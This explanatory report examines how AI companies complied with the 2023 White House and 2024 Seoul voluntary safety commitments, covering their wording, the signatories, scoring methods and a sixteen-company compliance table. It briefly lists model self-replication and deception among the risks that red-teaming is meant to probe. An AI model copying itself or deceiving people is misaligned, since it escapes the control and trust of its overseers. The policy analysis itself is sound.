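# Company compliance with the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul voluntary AI commitments

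## What the companies promised and who signed

In 2023 and 2024, many leading AI companies made two sets of public promises to governments about how they would build, test and release their most powerful systems. Seven American companies agreed to the first set, eight voluntary commitments, at the White House on 21 July 2023. The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from 21 May 2024, when an AI summit hosted by the UK and South Korea opened in Seoul. More companies joined each list later, and 26 have now signed one or both. The promises are mostly about frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

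No law required these commitments, and neither text created a body to monitor the companies or set a penalty for breaking a promise. Researchers, watchdog groups and journalists have since used public evidence to try to work out what each company did. They have had to start from the wording of the commitments, which is looser in places than the announcements suggested.

### The eight White House commitments

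The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document with a preamble on safety, security and trust followed by eight numbered commitments. In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously or reveal dangerous abilities, in order to find its weaknesses. Company staff and independent experts would both do it for every major release, and would look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, the ability of a model to copy itself, and bias.
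2. Share information with other companies and with governments about safety risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Companies would limit access to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats and store the weights securely.
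4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, with bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and visual content with a watermark or with data on its origin, and build tools that can tell whether a given piece of content came from the company's own system.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, its limits, its proper and improper uses, the safety tests behind it and its effects on fairness and bias. The industry calls such a report a model card or system card.
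7. Give priority to research on the harms AI can do to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and support the staff who work on trust and safety.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from the technology.

Some of these promises are easier to check than others. A company either has a bounty programme or does not, but it is much harder to say what would break a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". This difference affects every later attempt to score compliance.

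The White House published a fact sheet on the same day, which AGORA archived as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet is broader than the commitments themselves in three places. First, companies agree in the fact sheet to test their systems before release. The numbered commitment on red-teaming gives no timing, although the preamble describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. Second, the fact sheet promises that users will know when "content" is AI-generated, while the full commitment covers only sound and images, not text. Third, the fact sheet includes an agreement, absent from the commitments, that model weights should be released only when the release is intended and the security risks have been considered.

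Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted the missing text watermarks and two larger gaps in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. First, the companies had not agreed on when, if ever, to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta was already doing so with some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant. Second, the companies had not promised to do anything in particular with the results of red-teaming. Under the wording of the eight commitments, a company could find a serious danger in testing, publish the finding and release the model anyway. The text signed in Seoul ten months later partly closes this second gap.

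### Three rounds of signing, and a change of scope

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It announced Apple as the sixteenth on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which also reported progress on President Biden's executive order on AI.

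The second group signed a slightly different text from the first. Both versions open with a scope clause, which limits any commitment that mentions particular models. The July 2023 version limited these commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that this excluded any new model no more capable than GPT-4, and probably also narrow systems, however powerful at one task.

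That clause would have required almost nothing of most of the companies that joined in September. A firm such as Cohere could have released better models for years without overtaking OpenAI, and it would not have had to red-team or report on any of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore changed the threshold to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so the promises applied each time a company surpassed its own best model.

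The clause limits five of the eight commitments. Those on red-teaming, weight security, flaw reporting, content marking and model reports all include some form of the words "within scope", while those on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on great challenges do not. A company that releases a small, cheap model weaker than its flagship therefore does not have to publish a report on it under either version, even if most people end up using that model.

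The wording leaves other loose ends:

- "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each new release. With a bar fixed in July 2023, almost every later flagship falls within the first version. If the bar rises with the industry, a company that trails its rivals never reaches it.
- The July clause compares a new model with models already *released*. The September clause compares it with models the company has *produced*, which could include one it keeps in-house. A laboratory with a stronger unpublished model could argue that the weaker one it releases is out of scope. That would be a strained reading, but the words allow it.
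- Neither text settles whether the first seven companies took on the September clause. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the change as a modification of the commitments, which suggests one set of promises with a new scope and not two sets side by side.

The September version also adds qualifications that the July version lacked. Companies will red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". They will pay attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new sentence in the introduction recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in making AI systems. This was reasonable because the signatories now included companies that, as Wang and colleagues note, largely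 do not develop models and so have few weights to guard. But the additions also give a company more ways to explain why a promise did not apply to it.

Both versions say that companies "intend" to stand by the commitments until regulations on largely the same subjects take effect. The White House called them a bridge to government action. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, but nobody revoked the commitments, and under their text they still stand except where later laws cover the same issues. They are separate from the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point White House plan. Six companies signed that plan in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

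### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text is about as short as the White House one. Much of the White House list describes separate good practices, while the Seoul signatories promised something closer to a procedure, in which they would decide in advance how much risk is too much, test for it, and stop if they could not reduce it. They also promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, gives the deadline as the next summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and some signatories missed the deadline.

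Some companies already had safety policies before the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of these policies to METR itself, a non-profit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, and dates the first one to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The UK government's press release for the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, accordingly asks for frameworks from companies "where they have not done so already".

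The body of the text has three outcomes, spread over eight numbered paragraphs. Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up the first five.

In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Assessments should consider what the model can do, where it will run, how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, results from outside testers and governments.

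In paragraph II of the Seoul text, companies promised to set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which they would regard a model as intolerable without further safeguards. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes has one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies can define thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. Companies also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, take advice from "trusted actors" and monitor how close each model is to a threshold.

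Under paragraph III, companies set out how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by securing its weights. Paragraph IV covers models that reach a threshold anyway. A company may continue developing or deploying such a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard is enough, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

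This is the strongest promise in either text, and the announcement led with it. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, welcomed it in the UK government's press release but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The pledge links test results to the decision to release, a link that Ee and O'Brien had found missing in 2023. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company that sets its thresholds very high may never have to stop anything.

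Paragraph V is a promise to keep investing in all of this as the science develops.

Outcome 2, which consists only of paragraph VI, covers accountability inside the company. Signatories promise to follow the first five paragraphs by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources, and by keeping their internal governance under review.

Outcome 3 is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies commit to telling the public how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, they commit to explaining "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their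 adherence to it. The words "if at all" mean that a company could in principle comply by stating that no outsider takes part.

The signatories also said that their approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve", and they agreed to publish any changes and their reasons for them. A company that weakens its framework therefore breaks its commitment if it does not disclose the change, though the weakening is not in itself a breach.

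In the opening paragraphs of the Seoul text, the signatories affirm that they will implement "current best practices". The list that follows has the same eight items as the White House commitments, in the same order and almost the same words, from red-teaming to addressing the world's greatest challenges. It omits most of the detail, including what a model report should contain and who should have access to the weights. Still, it extended the outline of the White House promises to xAI and to companies in France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had signed the White House commitments.

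The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This definition would have covered a model that only equalled GPT-4, which the July 2023 scope clause would have excluded. Companies with less advanced models can still argue that they have no frontier models and so nothing to assess. That argument is weaker as a reason not to publish a framework, which every signatory promised to do by the summit.

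### Who signed in Seoul

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral is French, Naver and Samsung are South Korean, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company.

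Four more companies appeared on the British government's list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit was due to open: Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, spotted the additions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the text, gives that day as its last update, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, includes all four among the signatories.

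Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments and twenty signed the Seoul ones, for a total of 26 companies. Ten signed both: the original White House seven plus Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. Six signed only the White House commitments (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and the other ten signed only the Seoul ones.

### Who was supposed to check

No one was formally responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues call this a key design flaw of the White House commitments, because the companies made their promises in public but no one created a mechanism to monitor compliance or inform the public about it. Apart from the model reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they had done, so a company could protect its model weights well without any public evidence that it did. The Seoul text is better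 on this point because the framework is itself a public document with a due date, and paragraph VII adds a general duty of openness. But the companies still report on themselves.

The UK and the United States each have a government AI institute that tests AI models, the closest thing to an official examiner. Neither set of commitments gives these institutes any power over the signatories, so in practice a company decides what to hand over. Seoul signatories should, however, share what they cannot publish with trusted actors, including "home governments" and the bodies they appoint.

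Both institutes have changed their names. The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, under a plan the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff there have been reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

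## Deciding what counts as keeping a promise

People can read the same documents carefully and still disagree about whether a company kept its promises. When Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories, two team members first judged every company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgments. The team attributed much of this disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. Because the rules for assessing compliance can affect the result as much as the company's conduct, assessors need to decide in advance how literally to read the promises, what evidence to accept, how to score it, and what date the score applies to.

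### The letter of a promise and its purpose

The fourth White House commitment, on flaw reporting, has a clear test. Companies can meet it by setting up a bounty, contest or prize, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. A company that has done neither has broken the promise, and outsiders can find out, because a bounty must be publicised to attract reports.

The second commitment is much harder to break. Its heading is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and a single meeting would count as that, as arguably would a plan to hold one. The body of the commitment contains a firmer promise, to set up or join a forum, but a company could join one, never tell the other members anything and still have kept that promise. The text adds only that the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks.

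An auditor who reads the commitments literally would pass a company that joined an information-sharing forum but shared nothing, while one who reads for purpose would ask whether anyone was ever told about a danger. The literal reading is fairer in one way, because it uses the words the companies agreed to, and two auditors are more likely to reach the same answer with it. Reading for purpose catches token compliance, but it tempts the auditor to add duties that no company agreed to.

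Even a literal reading takes judgment. To score a broad commitment, researchers usually break it into indicators, which are narrow questions that are each answered separately. The bounty promise lets companies choose between two options, but Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. A company that took only one, as the promise allowed, got half marks.

An auditor should keep both readings separate from the question of whether a company's framework is adequate. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether following it would control the risk. A company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The distinction is slightly less clear for the Seoul commitments, because they specify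 some of what a framework must contain, such as thresholds and the reasons for them. A framework without thresholds therefore breaks the promise, whereas thresholds that seem too high are mostly a matter of adequacy.

### What the hedges do

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text. Two of these are in paragraph I, where the phrase qualifies the duties to assess risks before and during training and to consider test results. The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

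If the company decides when testing during training is appropriate, it can never fail that part of the commitment, so an indicator based on it measures nothing. If the auditor decides, the auditor has to apply a standard the companies never agreed to, such as requiring tests during training whenever a developer expects a big jump in ability. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the company's reasons. A developer that skipped these tests and explained why has at least used its discretion, while one that never mentions them has given no sign of having considered them.

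The exception in paragraph VII, for risk and commercial secrets, leaves the company to weigh the harm of disclosure against the benefit, using facts that outsiders cannot see. The exception can justify redacting a report, but it rarely justifies having no report. Publishing the steps by which a model helped someone make a pathogen would clearly increase risk. It is much harder to see the danger in saying that the company tested for such help and whether the model crossed a threshold.

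The White House texts also contain loopholes. One is the September 2023 qualification about contractual obligations, since companies have considerable control over which contracts they sign. Another, in both versions, is that model reports must include tests for dangerous abilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed in November 2026, has a similar hedge, providing for outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French safety group, that the Call lacks teeth.

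### Where the evidence comes from

The simplest rule is to accept only companies' own publications as evidence. Wang and colleagues did this, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Anyone can check the resulting scores, and a company can raise its own by publishing more. The weakness is that the scores depend on what companies choose to publish.

An auditor can also question companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sent 35 questions to nine companies in April 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading developers twice a year. Five companies replied. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It also found it hard to tell whether a company that disclosed little was also doing little.

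Asking can change scores a great deal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers out of 100 on how open they are about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, recount that the average was 37 in 2023, when the team relied on information already in public. In 2024 the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from companies disclosing things for the first time, on 16.6 indicators each on average. Some of those companies had presumably been doing the same things all along. (The average fell back to about 40 in 2025, but by then the team had changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so the fall is hard to interpret.)

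The third option is to give an outside reviewer access to the company's internal evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence by depth. Organisation charts, board minutes and public statements show how a company means to govern itself. Internal reports and process documents show whether it has put those intentions into procedures, and staff interviews show whether anyone follows them. The deepest level consists of test results, system logs and the models themselves. A reviewer who sees only the first group could easily miss that a company no longer follows its own rules.

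Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information is rarely detailed enough to support firm conclusions, for instance about whether a company softened or withheld bad test results. They propose four levels of audit. The first takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on access to several versions of a model and limited internal information. The top two are meant to address the possibility that a company is deliberately deceiving its auditor. Neither was feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026, so even an auditor with inside access would have had to take some things on trust. Homewood and colleagues also warn that reviewers may go easy on a client they want to keep.

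### What silence is worth

The White House signatories agreed to publish model reports that included descriptions of their red-teaming and safety procedures, but they had no duty to publish other evidence. A company that has never mentioned a programme to detect insider threats may have none, or may have an excellent one that it prefers not to discuss, so its silence does not prove a breach. Silence about a bounty is much stronger evidence of one, because a bounty only works if people know about it.

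The Seoul commitments are different because paragraph VII makes openness itself a promise. A company that publishes nothing about how it assesses risk has broken that promise unless an exception applies, even if it has done the assessments that paragraph I requires. Under paragraph VIII, a company that involves no outsiders must still say so.

A company's score can depend heavily on how the auditor treats missing evidence. Suppose an auditor checks a company on ten indicators. Public evidence shows that the company met five and broke two, and there is no evidence on the other three. If the auditor counts missing evidence as failure, the company scores five out of ten, or 50%. If the auditor leaves out the three unknowns, it scores five out of seven, or 71%. The company's true score is at most 80%, which it would reach if it had met all three unknown indicators.

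Now suppose that the same company had managed to keep its two failures quiet, so that the auditor had evidence of five successes and nothing else:

| How silence counts | Failures public | Failures hidden |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | 50% |
| Left out | 71% | 100% |
| As success (the upper limit) | 80% | 100% |

Leaving a promise out of the score when a company has disclosed nothing about it rewards the company for hiding bad news. Counting it as broken, as Wang and colleagues did, removes that reward but gives a careful, secretive company the same score as a careless one. It can also mislead readers. If the evidence shows that a company kept five promises and broke two, and the other three are unknown, its score is 50%, and readers will probably think it broke half its promises. Reporting all three counts avoids both problems, though they are harder to fit in a headline than a single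 score.

### Who should have to prove it

Scoring silence as failure puts the burden of proof on the company, and there is a good case for doing so. The company knows what it did, and outsiders may have no way to find out. The companies also made these promises in public and received credit for them. They can often disclose more than they do. According to Wan and colleagues, every developer scored in the transparency index in both 2023 and 2024 released new information when the index team asked for reports.

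The main objection is security, because a full account of how a company guards its model weights would be useful to a thief. Some information is also not the company's alone to release, such as what governments or rivals have shared in confidence. Confidential reviews reduce this problem but carry their own risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Another objection is that a burden of proof favours companies with staff to write documents. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

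Security concerns can justify withholding the details of a safeguard, but they are a weak reason for not describing it in outline. A company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to get past it. Wang and colleagues looked for three practices that protect model weights, and each had been disclosed by at least one company. It therefore seems fair to expect a company to show that it acted and roughly how, and to deny it credit if it does not. However, a lack of disclosure is not enough evidence to accuse the company of breaking its promise.

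### Marks and dates

Yes/no indicators leave less room for personal judgment than grades do, and anyone who disagrees with an answer can see exactly what to dispute. But they also lose a lot of detail, since a company that tested a model for an afternoon and one that tested it for three months may both get a "yes". Adding up the answers also creates unintended weights, because a commitment split into seven indicators counts for more in the total than one split into two.

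Grades can record quality. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose marking frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including credibility and how likely the company is to comply. A framework gets a C if the effort behind it is "just short of commensurate with the stakes", a D if it is not commensurate and an E if it is clearly not. Alaga and colleagues admit that these tiers may be hard to distinguish and that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. The Future of Life Institute handles this by averaging grades from a panel of experts, who each decide how much weight to give each indicator. Averaging evens out individual quirks, but the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the experts disagreed.

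Homewood and colleagues suggest making vague promises easier to score by turning each one into a list of concrete checks. A promise to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe) accurate after release might become a check that two named people monitor it and that someone reviews the threats every quarter. They would also let a reviewer report that there is too little information to decide, which a yes/no scheme does not allow.

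The verdict also depends on the date an auditor uses. Judging the Seoul frameworks by the Paris summit deadline tests the promise as the companies made it, and a company that published a month late fails. Judging them as they stand today gives that company credit, but it also catches a company that published on time and later removed the important parts. Recording both results distinguishes companies that published late from those that never published. Sometimes the complaint is mainly about lateness, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model report came out weeks after the model.

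The White House commitments have no deadline. According to the July text, companies were making them "immediately", so an auditor has to choose a cutoff date. Wang and colleagues used the end of 2024, which gave the first seven signatories over seventeen months to act and Apple only five. Rankings can also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems.

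### Four verdicts

A percentage hides most of these distinctions. Four verdicts preserve them better, and they keep the same meanings from here on:

- Substantive compliance: the company did what the promise was for, and public evidence shows it.
- Nominal compliance: the company produced something that answers to the promise in form but lacks its required content.
- Non-compliance: the promised act was due, and the company did not do it.
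- Not shown: no public evidence settles whether the company did what it promised.

A company complied in substance with the promise to publish a safety framework if its framework has thresholds, the reasons for them and a procedure for models that reach them. It complied in name only if it published a document that is called a safety framework and discusses responsible AI but has no thresholds. It did not comply if it published nothing by the summit, though a framework published later receives a second verdict with its own date.

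"Required content" means only what the commitment itself calls for, even if an auditor would like to see more. A company graded "not shown" may be the most careful or the least, so the grade should not be read as a middling one. None of the four grades applies if a promise never fell due. For example, a company that makes no audio or images has nothing to watermark, and giving it a pass would inflate its score.

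## Scoring sixteen companies on the White House commitments

### Asking the companies

In July 2024, a year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each of the eight commitments. All but Inflection replied. The tech sector had made "some welcome progress, with big caveats", according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a short summary of her article. Companies were doing more red-teaming and more work on watermarks. Wang and colleagues add that Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and publishing reports on models.

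Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news report on the same anniversary, included harsher views from outside critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-replication.

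In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies about the White House commitments and an accord on AI and elections that 27 companies had signed in Munich that February. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates companies only on the elections accord. Twelve of the 27 companies replied. The staff rated how specific and complete each company's claims were. According to an appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), they assumed good faith and did not check the claims against outside information. The highest possible rating was therefore "commitment met per self-report".

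The Brennan Center also published the replies, some of which cover the White House commitments. In Amazon's emailed reply, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company had tested its Nova models extensively and worked with other firms on ways to red-team for weapons risks and deception, but she gave no results.

Google's reply, in the same file as Schrantz's, addresses the eight commitments in order. Under information sharing, Google listed signing the Seoul commitments, supporting a government research programme and contributing to an industry safety benchmark. None of these involves telling a rival or a government about a specific danger. Under weight security, Google wrote that it stores its models in its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework. It did not mention a programme to detect insider threats, which the commitment requires.

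Inflection was more candid. In January 2025, eighteen months after promising outside testing, it said it had no formal watermarking system, still only planned to publish regular reports, and was "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models. It also claimed to encrypt its model weights and restrict access to staff who had passed extra background checks.

Admissions like Inflection's are useful evidence, since a company has little reason to invent them. Inflection's claims about weights are much weaker, because outsiders cannot check them. Companies answering an open question can also choose what counts as an answer. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

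### Thirty questions for each company

Wang and colleagues' own study is much more systematic. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each with wording from the White House text and a written criterion for passing. For instance, they split one sentence of the seventh commitment into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company passed the indicator on internal red-teaming only if it described its own testing separately from outsiders' testing and covered misuse, societal risks, and national security.

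With sixteen companies, this made 480 judgments. The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as model reports, blog posts and safety policies. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the pages it found. They reviewed hundreds of documents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024. These were all the companies' own publications, so this study, too, is a review of self-descriptions, but the researchers asked the same questions about every company and gave no credit for silence or vague claims.

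For indicators about a particular model, the team judged each company on its flagship. It used o1 for OpenAI, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, and Gemini 1.0 for Google. Gemini 1.0 was an odd choice, since Google listed Gemini 1.5 among its most advanced models in its reply to the Brennan Center.

The two researchers who did the first scoring agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments (75.6%), and the full team of four discussed the other 117 until they settled on an answer. The questions were yes/no and about half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial, though it was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The team published a reason for every score, so anyone can look up a point and dispute it.

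### The sixteen scores

Overall scores range from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, with a median of 50%. In the table, "Forum" means membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The last column shows scores recalculated from the study's data, leaving out any indicator a company passed only because it did not apply, such as image watermarking for a company that makes no images.

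| Company | Signed | Forum | Points out of 30 | Score | Without automatic passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
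| IBM | Sept 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% | 46.2% |
| Nvidia | Sept 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Salesforce | Sept 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Cohere | Sept 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% | 34.6% |
| Adobe | Sept 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 26.9% |
| Palantir | Sept 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 30.4% |
| Scale AI | Sept 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 26.9% |
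| Stability AI | Sept 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

OpenAI missed five points. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had a programme to detect insider threats, empowered a trust and safety team or helped citizens understand AI, and they thought it reported too little about its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

Apple earned its four points for joining a government consortium, describing what its models can do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. It had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff, which partly excuses its score. But Apple already had a bug bounty programme, which it had extended to the computer system that runs its AI but not to the AI itself. It had also announced that it would label AI-generated images, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

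A company's stated support for the commitments was a poor guide to its score. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep the pledges under President Trump. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. These three companies scored 36.7%, 36.7% and 50%, respectively. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and they scored 80% and 73.3%.

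### Forum members and early signers

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4%. Wang and colleagues give 40.7% as the average for the other ten companies, though the scores they list for those companies average 39.3%. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, scored four points higher than IBM, the highest-scoring non-member.

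Membership itself accounts for a small part of this gap. Two of the 30 indicators are whether a company shares safety information with other companies and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information on risks. Every member passed both because it was a member. The researchers did not require evidence that it had ever warned another member of a danger. Three other companies each earned one of these points, IBM and Salesforce for belonging to the AI Alliance, a broader industry group, and Stability AI for its commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material. Without these two indicators, the members' lead would shrink from about 35 percentage points to about 32.

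The automatic passes, by contrast, narrow the gap because most of them went to companies outside the Forum. Without them, the gap grows to about 40 points.

Early signers also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September (or 42.9% when calculated from the listed scores). Wang and colleagues think the first group's extra time to publish documents is unlikely to be the main reason, because both groups had more than fifteen months. They suggest that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments.

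These are nearly the same finding, though, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Only Inflection can help separate the effect of signing early from whatever goes with membership. It scored 36.7%, level with the weakest of the September signers. One company cannot settle the question, but Inflection's score does not support the idea that signing early made a difference.

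Forum members may have scored higher because they were the companies building the largest general-purpose models, which the commitments were aimed at, and already had red teams and model reports to write about. This is a simpler explanation than membership itself, and the gap does not show that joining the Forum makes a company keep its promises. The Forum's technical reports, which are partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments, may have helped. Money alone does not explain the gap, since Apple, Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce are also wealthy.

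### Results by commitment

Averages for the eight commitments range from 16.7% to 92.2%. The averages below are calculated from the company scores above, so two of them differ slightly from those in the paper.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35.4% | 2 | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 51.6% | 2 | 0 |
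| Model weight security | 3 | 16.7% | 0 | 11 |
| Flaw reporting | 2 | 34.4% | 3 | 8 |
| Content labelling | 4 | 92.2% | 14 | 1 |
| Model reports | 7 | 64.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 54.7% | 1 | 0 |
| Great challenges | 3 | 35.4% | 0 | 5 |

The red-teaming average is low mainly because few companies tested for everything on the White House list. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for covering all the listed risks. Amazon and Meta missed it because there was no evidence that they tested for self-replication or for the effects of giving models tools. Microsoft missed it because its testing framework did not include self-replication. These findings agree with what Stein-Perlman had told Transformer about Microsoft and Meta.

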